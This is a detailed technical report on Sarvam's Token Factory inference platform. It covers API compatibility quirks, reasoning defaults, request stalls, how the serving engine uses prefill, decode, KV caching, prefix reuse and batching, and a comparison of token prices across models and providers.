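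Sarvam returns an error if the key is invalid, the account has no credit or the model's name is wrong. Model names are case-sensitive, so "GLM5.3" fails. If the request succeeds, the reply contains the summary in a field called "content" and the model's reasoning in "reasoning_content", according to Sarvam's *Chat Completion*. A third field, "finish_reason", is "stop" if the model finished its answer and "length" if it reached the limit first. The reply also includes the number of tokens the model used.

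The program can instead stream the reply, receiving it in pieces as the model produces it. The reasoning arrives before the answer, so a chat application must either show the reasoning or leave the user waiting.

Sarvam does not store conversations, according to *Sarvam.ai*, LiteLLM's guide to using Sarvam through its open-source software, which lets a program call many companies' models in one format. Each request must therefore contain everything the model needs to know, including the earlier questions and answers, so requests grow as the conversation continues.

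The developer can try Gemma on the same question by replacing glm5.3 with gemma4. The key and the address stay the same, and the answer arrives in the same field. Sarvam suggests keeping the model's name in a settings file so that a company can compare models on its own prompts without editing the program.

The many programs that use OpenAI's software package to send requests can keep it and replace OpenAI's address and key with Sarvam's. Sarvam calls this "a two-line change" in its guide for customers who use the package to reach Google's Gemini. Those customers also have to change the model's name, since Token Factory doesn't offer Gemini.

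The single API is one account with several addresses. The chat models accept requests at /v2/chat/completions and at /v2/responses, which follows a newer OpenAI format. Prism and Clef use a separate Decisions API, and EmbeddingGemma 2 has its own address. A developer can't switch from GLM-5.3 to Prism by changing only the model name, because the requests and replies have different formats. Sarvam's speech models are outside Token Factory but use the same key and credits. A voice agent can call Saaras to turn speech into text, a Token Factory model to write a reply, and Bulbul to speak it.

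### Where "OpenAI-compatible" ends

All the chat models support streaming, structured output such as JSON, and tool calling, in which the model sends the customer's program a request to do something, such as look up an order. A program that relies on other features may not work properly with a Token Factory model if it was written for OpenAI or for a different Token Factory model.

Reasoning is the setting most likely to cause surprises, because the models have different defaults.

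| Model | Reasoning when the request doesn't mention it | Can the customer turn it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | Low | Yes |
| Sarvam 105B Conversations | Off | Always off |
| GLM-5.3 | Maximum | No |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | High | No |
| Gemma 4 31B | Off | Off unless requested |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | High | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Maximum | No |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | On | Yes |

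A developer who changes only the model name from gemma4 to glm5.3 goes from no reasoning to the maximum. The answers may improve, but they take longer, and Sarvam bills the reasoning as output. Anyone comparing the two models should set the reasoning level explicitly.

The permitted reasoning levels differ too. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 accepts "low", "high" and "max", and treats "medium" as "high". Sarvam 105B Conversations accepts a level but ignores it. GLM-5.3 accepts "max" at the chat address but rejects it at the Responses address, where the customer must omit the setting to get maximum reasoning. Omitting it with GLM-5.3 Flash gives only "high", so the Responses address seems to offer no way to request the maximum for that model. LiteLLM hides some of these differences by changing an unsupported level to one the model accepts. This prevents errors, but a customer who asks GLM-5.3 for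 medium reasoning gets high reasoning and pays for it.

With these defaults, GLM-5.3 can easily return empty answers, a problem GLM-5.2 already had in the beta. If a chat request doesn't set an output limit, GLM-5.3 stops at 2,048 tokens, and its reasoning, set to the maximum by default, can use all of them. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, Sarvam returns such a reply with the success code 200, so a program that looks only for error codes won't detect the problem. It has to check whether "content" is empty and "finish_reason" is "length".

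Sarvam advises a limit of at least a few thousand tokens for high or maximum reasoning, but its sample request for GLM-5.3 during the beta had a limit of 2,000, which was lower than the default. The beta version set no limit at the Responses address unless the customer did, so a long chain of reasoning could become expensive. LiteLLM recommends setting a limit explicitly for every model.

OpenAI's format lets a program send a link to an image, but Token Factory rejects links. The request has to contain the image itself, encoded as text in a format called base64, so a program that now sends links would have to download and encode each image first. Base64 makes an image a third larger because it uses four characters for every three bytes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 accepts requests of up to 32 mebibytes, which leaves room for slightly less than 24 mebibytes of original images.

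Each request produces one answer. OpenAI's chat format has a setting, "n", for requesting several answers to the same prompt, which is useful for comparing drafts or checking whether a model answers consistently. Sarvam rejects any value above one for all models, at both the old and the new address. A customer who wants five drafts must send five requests, each of which counts towards the limit on requests per minute.

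Some incompatibilities in the beta were harder to detect. GLM-5.3 accepted an instruction to make only one tool call at a time but could still make several, so a program that expected one could miss the rest. If a request listed more than four stop sequences (strings at which the model should stop writing), the API returned the error for an overloaded server. Programs usually respond to that error by waiting and resending the same request, which would fail again.

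### Requests to Sarvam 105B that stall

LiteLLM reports a more serious fault with Sarvam 105B, Sarvam's own main model. Some requests to it at the /v2 address stall and never produce an answer. LiteLLM therefore sends requests for this model and its conversation version to the older /v1 address, and uses /v2 for all other models. It doesn't give the cause or say how often requests stall, and Sarvam's list of common problems and remedies doesn't include the fault.

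A stall can last a long time because the program can't detect that the answer isn't coming. By default, LiteLLM waits ten minutes when a developer uses it inside a program, and 100 minutes when a company runs it as a separate server for several programs. For customers who want to use /v2 anyway, LiteLLM recommends automatic retries and a time limit slightly longer than the slowest response they expect. Its example uses 120 seconds and two retries. If the first attempt stalls and the second works, the user waits two minutes plus the normal response time, which may be acceptable for a report but is far too long for a phone call.

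Customers can avoid the stalls by using /v1, but /v1 rejects the setting that turns off Sarvam 105B's reasoning. To get quick answers without reasoning, they must either risk a stall at /v2 or use the conversation version, which never reasons but has a context window a quarter as large. At /v1, the conversation version also limits each answer to 8,192 tokens.

LiteLLM versions before 1.112.0 send every request for a Sarvam-hosted model to /v1, which serves only Sarvam's two chat models. Companies using these versions have to update before they can reach GLM, Gemma or DeepSeek on Token Factory through LiteLLM.

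## How the platform processes a request

Suppose a law firm sends DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 contracts totalling 100,000 tokens (about 75,000 English words) and asks for a summary of up to 2,000 tokens. Business Standard, citing Sarvam, reports that requests pass through three layers. The control plane manages incoming requests, sends each one to suitable GPUs and adjusts capacity to demand. The cache keeps reusable results from earlier prompts so the GPUs don't process the same text twice. The inference engine runs the model and produces the answer.

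Most large inference services have these three parts. Sarvam describes them only briefly, but researchers and other companies have published far more about how they work.

### Checks and routing

Sarvam checks the key, the credit, the model's name and the length before a request takes up a GPU, so that requests bound to fail don't occupy one. It rejects a request if the prompt and the output limit together exceed the context window. The law firm's request needs 102,000 tokens and the window holds 1,048,576, so it passes this check.

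In the August beta, Sarvam AI estimated the length of a prompt instead of counting its tokens. It assumed four bytes of text per token, plus a fixed allowance for each image. That works for English, but a five-character Hindi word and the space after it take sixteen bytes, so the estimate is four tokens, while Sarvam's early tokenizer used about two. A long Hindi document could therefore fail the length check even though it fitted the context window. The November documentation for the DeepSeek model gives the limit in tokens and doesn't mention an estimate, so Sarvam may have fixed this.

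An account's request allowance refills steadily, according to Sarvam AI's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits*. With a limit of 50 requests a minute, an account that has used up its allowance can send another request after 1.2 seconds instead of waiting for the next minute to begin. A program that exceeds the limit gets error 429, while error 503 means that the model is overloaded. Sarvam advises waiting and trying again in both cases. A more expensive plan helps only with error 429, because it raises the customer's limit without adding GPUs.

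The control plane then has to choose a machine. In an August job advertisement, Sarvam described its GPUs as a shared fleet of Hoppers (the generation that includes the H100) and Blackwells, spread over many machines. Such a fleet usually runs several copies of a popular model at once. A good router considers both how busy each copy is and whether it still holds the results of the firm's previous request, which could let it skip most of the work.

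Adding capacity takes time because a new copy of a model has to load before it can answer requests. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 Flash takes up 320 gigabytes, so loading it takes 32 seconds even at 10 gigabytes a second. During a sudden surge in requests, the existing copies have to handle the extra load until the new copy is ready, and some customers may see error 503.

### Why reading and writing strain a GPU differently

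The engine reads the whole prompt in the prefill stage, then writes the answer one token at a time in the decode stage.

A GPU has to fetch a parameter from memory before it can calculate with it. During prefill, the engine already has every token of the prompt, so it can fetch a parameter once and use it for thousands of tokens. During decode, each token depends on the one before, so for a single user the engine has to fetch all the active parameters again for every token it writes.

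Sarvam 30B running on a Blackwell GPU illustrates the difference. NVIDIA says the chip can perform up to 20 quadrillion calculations a second with four-bit numbers and has a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second. The model has 2.4 billion active parameters. Each takes up half a byte and needs about two calculations per token, a multiplication and an addition.

| Work | Time to fetch parameters | Time to calculate |
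|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 100,000 tokens | 1.9 milliseconds | 24 milliseconds |
| Decode of one token for one user | 0.15 milliseconds | 0.00024 milliseconds |

The prefill row assumes that the GPU fetches all 30 billion parameters, because 100,000 tokens will between them use every expert. The table uses speeds that no real system reaches, and it leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows faster than the length of the prompt. The imbalance is too large for these simplifications to change the conclusion. The GPU spends most of prefill calculating, but in decode for one user it spends more than 99% of the time waiting for memory.

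Sarvam's decision model, Prism, returns probabilities instead of text, so it probably needs little computation beyond prefill. That would help explain how it can respond in a fraction of a second even though it is built on Sarvam's largest model.

### Separate GPUs for the two stages

The law firm's contracts may reach a GPU that is already streaming answers to twenty other people. If prefill takes a second and the GPU does nothing else during that time, all twenty answers pause for a second. The engine can instead split the contracts into pieces and generate a few tokens for everyone between pieces, which shortens the pauses but makes the law firm wait longer.

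When separate groups of GPUs read prompts and write answers, neither task interrupts the other, and the operator can size each group to suit the workload. A service that summarises contracts needs more GPUs for reading, while one whose models reason at length needs more for writing.

The drawback is that the KV cache produced by prefill has to be sent from one GPU to the other. This can take a noticeable amount of time if the cache is large and the GPUs are in different machines. Splitting also needs at least two GPUs per model, and one group of GPUs may sit idle while requests queue for the other.

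*DistServe* (Zhong et al., 2024) showed that running the stages on separate GPUs lets a service handle more requests within set limits on both the wait for the first token and the pace of the rest. *Mooncake* (Qin et al., 2024) describes the system behind Moonshot AI's chatbot Kimi, which also separates the stages and stores KV caches in the ordinary memory and disks of the whole cluster. By August 2026 all the major serving programs supported the split, according to RDP's *Disaggregated Inference* (2026), which cites reported throughput gains of two to three times on systems with several GPUs. RDP sells GPU servers, so it has a commercial interest in promoting a technique that uses several GPUs. Nvidia measured a smaller gain for Sarvam 30B, of 1.5 times in output speed per user.

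Sarvam says its engine separates prefill from decode, which could mean running them on separate GPUs or only at separate times on the same one. Other evidence suggests separate GPUs, at least for some models. Sarvam listed such a set-up among its optimisations when it released the weights of its two large models. The August advertisement sought someone to run and extend a system, such as Mooncake, that splits the stages across machines and moves KV caches between them. It is unclear which Token Factory models run this way.

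### How large the KV cache gets

In every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token it processes. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant, then takes information from their values. If the engine didn't store the keys and values, it would have to process the contracts again for each token of the summary. A 2,000-token summary would then require processing about 200 million tokens instead of 102,000.

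The size of the cache in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value. A key-value head is one set of keys and values within a layer, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains.

NVIDIA gives Sarvam 30B 19 layers but doesn't list the other dimensions. Take four key-value heads of 64 numbers each, at two bytes per number, as an illustration. A prompt of 100,000 tokens then needs:

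2 × 19 × 4 × 64 × 2 × 100,000 = 1,945,600,000 bytes

That is about 1.9 gigabytes, or 19 kilobytes per token. With 128 numbers per head it would be 3.9 gigabytes. (Sarvam's own API never accepted so long a prompt for this model. At its limit of 64,000 tokens the cache would take 1.2 gigabytes.)

The figure is low because attention heads share keys and values. If the model had 64 heads and each kept its own, the same prompt would take up 31 gigabytes.

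The cache limits how many people a GPU can serve at once. At one byte per parameter, Sarvam 30B leaves about 50 of an H100's 80 gigabytes free, which is enough for 25 prompts of 100,000 tokens or nearly 700 of the short phone-call requests that Nvidia used in its tests. The engine needs some of that space for other things, so the actual numbers are lower.

A large cache also slows text generation, because the GPU reads the entire cache for every new token. A Blackwell GPU takes about 0.24 milliseconds to read 1.9 gigabytes, compared with 0.15 milliseconds to read the model's active parameters. So even after the model has processed the input, the law firm's summary may appear more slowly than a summary of a single page.

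Early serving programs wasted much of this memory because they couldn't know how long an answer would be and reserved one unbroken stretch for the longest answer allowed. If a customer set a limit of 2,000 tokens and the model wrote 200, the rest went unused. In their 2023 paper on *PagedAttention*, Kwon and colleagues found that only 20% to 38% of the reserved memory in the systems they examined held actual keys and values. Their method divides the cache into small blocks that can lie anywhere in memory, tracks them in a block table, and assigns a new block only when the last one is full. They built it into vLLM, which the cloud company Vultr uses in its instructions for running Sarvam's models. Sarvam expects applicants for the inference job to understand block tables and fragmentation in depth.

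### How Sarvam 105B compresses its cache

For each token and layer, Sarvam 105B stores one shorter list of numbers instead of full keys and values. The model can work out the keys and values for all its attention heads from this list. This takes extra calculation, but during decode the GPU has spare computing power and is limited by memory speed. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* confirms that the model still uses this kind of attention with the new November weights.

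Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B-FP8*, a description of the model published with its weights, gives a head dimension of 576. This is almost certainly the length of the stored list. DeepSeek-V3, which uses the same method, also stores 576 numbers, of which 512 hold the compressed keys and values and 64 mark the token's position. The formula loses its factor of 2, because one list does for both, and the number of heads no longer matters. Nvidia gives the model 32 layers, so at two bytes per number the cache for 100,000 tokens is:

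32 × 576 × 2 × 100,000 = 3,686,400,000 bytes

Without compression, each attention head would need 192 numbers for the key and 128 for the value, so just two heads would take more room than the compressed list. If the model has 64 heads, which would be normal for its size, the contracts would need 131 gigabytes, more than an H100 can hold. Compression reduces that to 3.7 gigabytes, about a thirty-sixth.

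Compressing the cache also makes it more practical to use separate GPUs. Over a network link of 400 gigabits a second, a common speed in GPU clusters, the compressed cache moves to another machine in about 0.07 seconds. The uncompressed cache would take 2.6 seconds, which would cancel much of the benefit.

By these figures, the larger model's cache is still about twice the size of Sarvam 30B's. Grouped-query attention can shrink the cache as much as compression does if enough heads share their keys and values, but compression lets each head have its own.

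### Reusing the start of a prompt

If the law firm asks a second question about the same contracts, its program has to send all 100,000 tokens again, because Sarvam doesn't store conversations. But if the KV cache from the first request is still available, the engine can load the keys and values for the contracts and run prefill only on the new tokens.

This works only for text at the start of the prompt, and only if it matches exactly, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. The first layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each token, and the next layer computes its keys and values from that mixture. If even one digit changes in the first line of page 1, the word "termination" on page 40 has different keys and values.

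Many developers put such a line at the top without considering the cache. If a prompt begins with the time, "14:03:22", followed by 3,000 tokens of instructions, a request sent a second later begins differently, and the engine has to read all 3,000 tokens again. Moving the time to the end keeps the instructions reusable. The law firm should likewise send the contracts first and the question last, because prompts that begin with different questions share almost no opening text that the engine can reuse.

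The German IT company T-Systems gives its customers similar advice in *Prefix caching*. A program that sends a folder of files should always sort them the same way, because otherwise their order may change between requests. In a long conversation, a program should add new messages at the end and leave the old ones unchanged. Some programs replace old messages with a summary to save tokens, but from that point on the cache no longer matches. The shorter prompt can then take longer to process than the long one would have.

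Prompts are usually matched in blocks of tokens. Morph, another service that hosts GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek models, reuses only whole blocks of the prompt. If a block held 64 tokens and two prompts shared their first 1,000 tokens, the engine could reuse the 15 whole blocks, or 960 tokens.

Conversations benefit most from reuse, because each turn repeats all the earlier ones. Mistral AI's *Prompt caching* also recommends it for instructions that a company sends with every request and for several requests about the same material. AI agents combine these uses. A coding agent may call a model fifty times on one task, each time with the same instructions and tool descriptions and a history that has grown by one step. A company that translates a thousand unrelated letters gains very little, unless its instructions are long.

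Sarvam and Nvidia used SGLang, a serving program that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, for Sarvam 30B. Zheng and colleagues developed a widely used method for SGLang to find the reusable part of a prompt. SGLang arranges stored prompts as a tree. Prompts that begin with the same instructions share a trunk and branch where they first differ, so SGLang stores the shared part once. For a new prompt, it follows the tree until the text no longer matches. When memory runs short, it discards the branches that have gone unused the longest. According to Nvidia, SGLang's scheduler also prioritizes requests that match something in the tree.

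Token Factory can reuse input for all seven models that LiteLLM supports, and Sarvam charges less for reused input on every chat model. It lists no reduced price for Prism, Clef or EmbeddingGemma 2.

Customers can't count on reuse for every request, because the keys and values may no longer be stored, or the router may send the request to a machine that never had them. Mistral lets its customers label related requests to make reuse more likely, but doesn't guarantee it. Reuse also doesn't speed up decode, so the law firm's second answer may start much sooner, but the model won't write it any faster.

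### Many users on one GPU

A GPU generating text for one user spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory. With batching, it generates the next token for, say, 32 users together, so it can use each parameter it fetches for several of them. Few people could afford these models without batching.

Older systems processed requests in fixed batches and waited until the last answer in the batch was finished, so a short answer could be delayed by a long one. In 2022, Yu and colleagues described *Orca*, which updates the batch after each token, returning any finished answer immediately and starting a waiting request in its place. Serving programs now generally work this way.

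Mixture-of-experts models need especially large batches. Sarvam 30B uses six of its 128 experts for each token, plus the shared one. If the choices were random, the GPU would have to fetch about 100 different experts in a layer to write one token for each of 32 users. That is about three experts per token, compared with six for a single user. With 256 users, it would fetch all 128, or half an expert per token. This makes such a model much cheaper per token on a busy machine.

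Cai, Frye and colleagues at the American inference company Modal argue in *How to serve trillions of tokens for trillion-parameter coding agents* (2026) that serving coding agents pays only at roughly trillions of tokens. Modal sells this service, so it has an interest in persuading companies not to try it themselves. But the arithmetic of mixture-of-experts models supports the general point that large scale is necessary.

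Larger batches make each user wait longer. The GPU has more to calculate for each round of tokens and more KV caches to read, and unlike the parameters, most of the caches are used for only one user. Suppose a group of GPUs can generate 80 tokens a second for each of 100 users, or 200 a second for each of 20 users. The larger batch produces 8,000 tokens a second in total and the smaller one 4,000. Users in the smaller batch get their answers two and a half times as fast, but each token takes twice as much GPU time.

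Sarvam offers DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 at two speeds. According to Sarvam, the standard version writes about 80 tokens a second and the interactive version more than 200. The law firm's 2,000-token summary therefore takes about 25 seconds on the standard version and under 10 on the interactive one, plus the time the model takes to read the contracts. If the model first reasons for 6,000 tokens, the wait grows to about 100 seconds on the standard version and under 40 on the interactive one.

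Someone who reads the answer as it appears may not need the faster, interactive version, because the standard version produces 80 tokens a second, or about 60 English words, which is far faster than anyone reads. The extra speed is more useful when they have to wait for the model to finish reasoning, or for an answer they can't use until it is complete, such as a program. For an agent that makes fifty calls in a row, each with 2,000 tokens of output, generating the output alone takes about 21 minutes on the standard version and under 9 on the interactive one.

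Sarvam calls the interactive version "high-throughput", although engineers normally use "throughput" to mean a machine's total output, not the speed of one answer. Sarvam doesn't explain in its documentation how it reaches the higher speed. Smaller batches or more GPUs for each copy of the model would make answers faster.

A third possibility is speculative decoding. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it processes a prompt. If the first three of four predicted tokens are right, the large model keeps them and supplies the fourth itself, producing four tokens for roughly one round of fetching parameters. In its August advertisement, Sarvam asked for someone who could train such small models and adjust them to the requests it receives. This adjustment matters for a company with many Indian-language customers, because a small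 model trained mostly on English would often make wrong predictions in Tamil, which save no time.

A given system has a trade-off between speed and total output, but better software can improve both. Cai and colleagues reported that their changes to how Kimi K2.6 is served made answers 2.8 times as fast for each user and increased total output across all users 5.6-fold.

### What outsiders have measured

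The speeds of the two DeepSeek versions are Sarvam's own figures, and no independent test of them appears to have been published by late November 2026. Artificial Analysis, which measures the speed and reliability of many inference services, listed only one Sarvam model, Sarvam 105B, at that time.

Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* gives no output speed for that model. Its summary has two unlabeled figures, 6.74 and 0.0%. The first is probably the number of seconds before the answer begins, including any reasoning, and the second is probably the share of requests that failed. If so, the model is reliable but too slow for a phone call at the high reasoning level that the firm tested.

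Artificial Analysis counts timeouts as failures, so its 0.0% failure rate is hard to reconcile with LiteLLM's report that some requests to Sarvam 105B stall. The stalls may be rare, or the testers may have used the older /v1 address, where LiteLLM doesn't report any stalls.

Sarvam also says it has doubled the number of tokens per second that its upgraded 105B model can generate on a single Nvidia GPU (Faisal, 2026, *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model, Claims Gemini Flash-Lite Performance*). This could mean that total output has doubled, which would lower Sarvam's costs, or that output for each user has doubled, which would shorten the wait. Vultr's *Sarvam 30B* includes benchmarks of the smaller model on Blackwell GPUs, but these apply to Vultr's machines and to a model that Sarvam has withdrawn from its API.

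Customers can measure the service by streaming answers to their own prompts and recording when the first token arrives and how quickly the others follow. Repeating the test at different times of day matters because batches grow with traffic. The slowest answers matter as much as the average. A company that runs a phone line on Token Factory, for example, needs to know the delay that 99% of requests stay within. Sarvam will judge its inference engineer partly on the same measure, according to its advertisement for the job.

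## What it costs, and how the prices changed in November

Sarvam sets Token Factory's prices in rupees per million tokens. It charges one rate for new input, a lower one for cached input (the part of a prompt for which the engine can reuse earlier work) and a higher one for output. The table gives the prices Sarvam listed in late November 2026. The dollar figures use LiteLLM's conversion rate of ₹94 to the dollar.

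| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Input / output in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | ₹10 | ₹0.25 | ₹25 | $0.11 / $0.27 |
| Sarvam 105B Conversations | ₹10 | ₹0.25 | ₹25 | $0.11 / $0.27 |
| Sarvam Prism | ₹4 | None | Free | $0.04 / free |
| GLM-5.3 | ₹126 | ₹20 | ₹390 | $1.34 / $4.15 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | ₹13.5 | ₹2.5 | ₹45 | $0.14 / $0.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | ₹35 | ₹10 | ₹90 | $0.37 / $0.96 |
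| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | ₹14 | ₹0.25 | ₹55 | $0.15 / $0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 Interactive | ₹25 | ₹0.5 | ₹105 | $0.27 / $1.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | ₹115 | ₹4 | ₹350 | $1.22 / $3.72 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | ₹200 | ₹20 | ₹950 | $2.13 / $10.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | ₹18 | ₹5 | ₹230 | $0.19 / $2.45 |
| Clef | ₹20 | None | Free | $0.21 / free |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | ₹2 | None | Free | $0.02 / free |

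Both Sarvam 105B versions and the standard DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 have introductory prices until the end of 2026. Sarvam doesn't list the later prices, so a company planning next year's budget should allow for a rise.

Some smaller models cost more than larger ones. Qwen 3.8 27B has less than a tenth of the parameters of GLM-5.3 Flash, but its output costs five times as much. This may be partly because GLM-5.3 Flash uses only 18 billion of its parameters for each token. That doesn't explain why Qwen's output also costs more than twice as much as that of the slightly larger Gemma 4 31B.

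### What goes on the bill

Sarvam bills reasoning as output, even for models whose reasoning the customer can't turn off, so a model with a lower price per token can cost more to use. Output costs ₹45 per million tokens on GLM-5.3 Flash and ₹90 on Gemma, and both models accept images. If each writes a thousand answers of 200 tokens, and GLM-5.3 Flash reasons for 1,000 tokens before each one, the output costs ₹54 on GLM-5.3 Flash and ₹18 on Gemma, which doesn't reason unless asked to.

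Prism, Clef and EmbeddingGemma 2 don't generate text, so customers pay only for input. If a shop uses Prism to sort 1,000 customer messages, and each comes to 250 tokens with its question and options, the job costs ₹1.

All prices exclude India's goods and services tax (GST), which normally adds 18%.

### Plans, free credits and request limits

Token prices are the same on every plan. A paid plan mainly buys higher request limits and better support.

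| Plan | Monthly fee | Requests a minute: GLM-5.3, Gemma, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | Requests a minute: Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay as you go | None | 50 | 60 |
| Pro | ₹9,999 | 200 | 200 |
| Growth | ₹49,999 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Business | ₹199,999 | At least as on Growth | At least as on Growth |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | Negotiated | Negotiated |

Sarvam doesn't list limits for GLM-5.3 Flash or the interactive DeepSeek version. A steady 50 requests a minute adds up to 2.16 million in a 30-day month, so a company is more likely to outgrow the no-fee plan in its busiest minutes than through its monthly total.

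The Business fee comes back as credits of the same value, so a company that would spend ₹200,000 a month on Sarvam's services anyway pays nothing extra for the plan. Growth customers pay ₹0.41 a minute for speech recognition instead of ₹0.49, but they would need to use about 625,000 minutes a month for that saving alone to cover the Growth fee.

Sarvam AI also caps the output of Sarvam 105B according to the customer's plan. The limit, which includes the model's reasoning, is 4,096 tokens on Starter (apparently the old name for the plan without a fee), 16,384 on Pro and 128,000 on Business. A customer without a paid plan who wants a long report from this model may have to request it in parts.

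New customers receive ₹100 in credits, which never expire and also work for the speech services. Until May 2026 they received ₹1,000, according to Sarvam AI's changelog. At current prices, ₹100 buys four million tokens of output from Sarvam 105B or about 256,000 from GLM-5.3. The credits are enough to try GLM-5.3 on a few dozen questions but not to test it thoroughly. Once they run out, requests fail with error 402 until the customer adds more.

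### The cut for DeepSeek

On or shortly after 20 November, Sarvam cut the prices of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 by almost half. Input fell from ₹25 to ₹14, cached input from ₹0.5 to ₹0.25 and output from ₹105 to ₹55. The model had cost more than its predecessor, V4 Flash, and is now cheaper. Sarvam first announced the new prices simply as a reduction and later called them introductory.

The interactive version now costs what the standard version did before the cut. Sarvam doesn't say how fast the standard version was then, so customers may have been getting the faster service at that price, and the standard version's lower price may partly reflect slower service. Processing requests in larger batches could make the service slower but less expensive to run.

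### Four prices for Sarvam 105B

Sarvam has changed the price of its own model more often, and has sometimes raised it. The last column of the table gives the blended price, which is the average price of a million tokens if three quarters are input and one quarter is output.

| Price of Sarvam 105B | Input | Output | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 5 August 2026 | ₹4 | ₹16 | ₹7 |
| From August | ₹29.28 | ₹73.20 | ₹40.26 |
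| In an earlier version of the November price list | ₹15 | ₹60 | ₹26.25 |
| Introductory, until the end of 2026 | ₹10 | ₹25 | ₹13.75 |

Faisal reports that Sarvam said it had cut the blended price by two-thirds, to ₹13.75. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型* (2026), gives the cut in dollars, from $0.44 to $0.15. The $0.44 matches the August price, because three parts at $0.32 and one part at $0.80 average to that figure. Compared with the ₹15 and ₹60 that Sarvam listed in November, the cut is slightly less than half.

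Long-standing customers still pay more than they did in the summer. The introductory price is two and a half times the older rate in Sarvam AI's *Pricing* for input and about one and a half times the older rate for output. Only cached input is cheaper, at ₹0.25, compared with ₹2.5 before August and ₹5 in the earlier November list.

The date of the last cut is unclear. Sarvam AI listed the introductory price in the model's documentation by 18 November, four days before it announced the upgraded weights. But its general price list still showed ₹15 and ₹60 for Sarvam 105B after the company had added DeepSeek's new price to it.

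### The cost of one request

Suppose the law firm has already sent its 100,000 tokens of contracts to the model. It now sends them again with 5,000 tokens of new material, such as the other side's proposed changes, and the model writes 2,000 tokens. On DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, if the engine can reuse its work on the contracts, the request costs:

(100,000 × ₹0.25 + 5,000 × ₹14 + 2,000 × ₹55) ÷ 1,000,000 = ₹0.205

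That is about ₹0.21. If the engine can't reuse anything, the firm pays ₹14 per million for all 105,000 input tokens, and the request costs ₹1.58. Reuse isn't guaranteed, so a cautious budget would use the higher figure.

| Model and price | Contracts reused | Nothing reused |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B, introductory | ₹0.13 | ₹1.10 |
| Sarvam 105B, at ₹15, ₹5 and ₹60 | ₹0.70 | ₹1.70 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | ₹0.21 | ₹1.58 |
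| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 before the cut | ₹0.39 | ₹2.84 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | ₹0.41 | ₹1.51 |
| Gemma 4 31B | ₹1.36 | ₹3.86 |
| GLM-5.3 | ₹3.41 | ₹14.01 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | ₹4.90 | ₹22.90 |

GLM-5.3 Flash has lower input and output prices than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, but it costs twice as much in this example when the contracts are reused, because its cached input costs ten times as much. Cached input also makes up much of a coding agent's bill. In November, Sarvam recommended GLM-5.3 Flash for the lowest price per token, but Sarvam 105B is now cheaper for input, cached input and output.

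Reuse also determines whether a customer from before August now pays less or more for Sarvam 105B. At the old rates, this request cost ₹0.30 with reuse and ₹0.45 without. It now costs less than half as much with reuse, but more than twice as much without.

For a law firm that asks a few dozen questions a day, these differences hardly matter, since even ₹4.90 is only about five US cents. A company that sends 10,000 such requests a day would pay about ₹2,000 a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 or ₹49,000 on Kimi K3.1 Pro. Reasoning can raise both bills considerably. If the model reasons for 6,000 tokens before it writes a 2,000-token answer, the request costs ₹0.54 on DeepSeek and ₹10.60 on Kimi.

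### Other sellers of the same models

Sarvam isn't consistently cheaper or more expensive than foreign sellers. For GLM-5.3 Flash, it charges $0.14 for input and $0.48 for output. A small foreign host charges $0.20 and $0.60, according to LLMBase's *105B (high)* page, where that host also advertises its service. Sarvam is cheaper for both, but a small host is a weak comparison, and Z.AI may sell its own model for less.

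Sarvam charges $0.37 for input and $0.96 for output on Gemma 4 31B. That is nearly four times the $0.10 and $0.25 that the comparison site modelcompare.dev lists in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite*. The site looks for the cheapest access to each model, so other hosts may well charge more than that. Still, a customer who has no reason to keep the computing in India could probably find Gemma for less.

Comparison sites can also be out of date. LLMBase lists Sarvam 105B at $0.04 for input and $0.17 for output, which are the rates from before August and well below the current ones.

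A company could instead run Sarvam 105B itself. Eight H100s cost about ₹772,000 for thirty days at the lowest monthly bid in the government's scheme. The same money buys about 56 billion tokens from Sarvam at the introductory blended price, and the company wouldn't need engineers to run the model. A company with less traffic could use a smaller machine. Kanchwala reports that a compressed version of the new weights takes up 65 gigabytes and runs on a single Nvidia card with 96 gigabytes of memory.

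### Does Sarvam 105B cost less than a fifth of Gemini's price?

When Sarvam released the upgraded model on 22 November, it claimed performance comparable to that of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at less than one-fifth of the price. Sarvam based the performance claim on its own tests. The price comparison is easier to check because Google publishes its rates for Flash-Lite, which are $0.30 for input, $0.03 for cached input and $2.50 for output.

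With three input tokens for every output token, Google's blended price is $0.85 and Sarvam's is $0.15, or 17% of Google's, so the claim is correct for that mix. An X user posted the same two figures. In a story that covers the post, Kanchwala treats the $0.15 as a conversion of Sarvam's ₹25 output price, but ₹25 is about $0.27.

Sarvam charges about a tenth as much as Google for output tokens, but more than a third as much for input tokens. Without caching, a request costs less than a fifth of Google's price only if it has fewer than about five input tokens for each output token, and many requests have far more.

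| Use | Sarvam 105B | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Sarvam's price as a share of Google's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million tokens, three quarters input | ₹13.75 | ₹79.90 | 17% |
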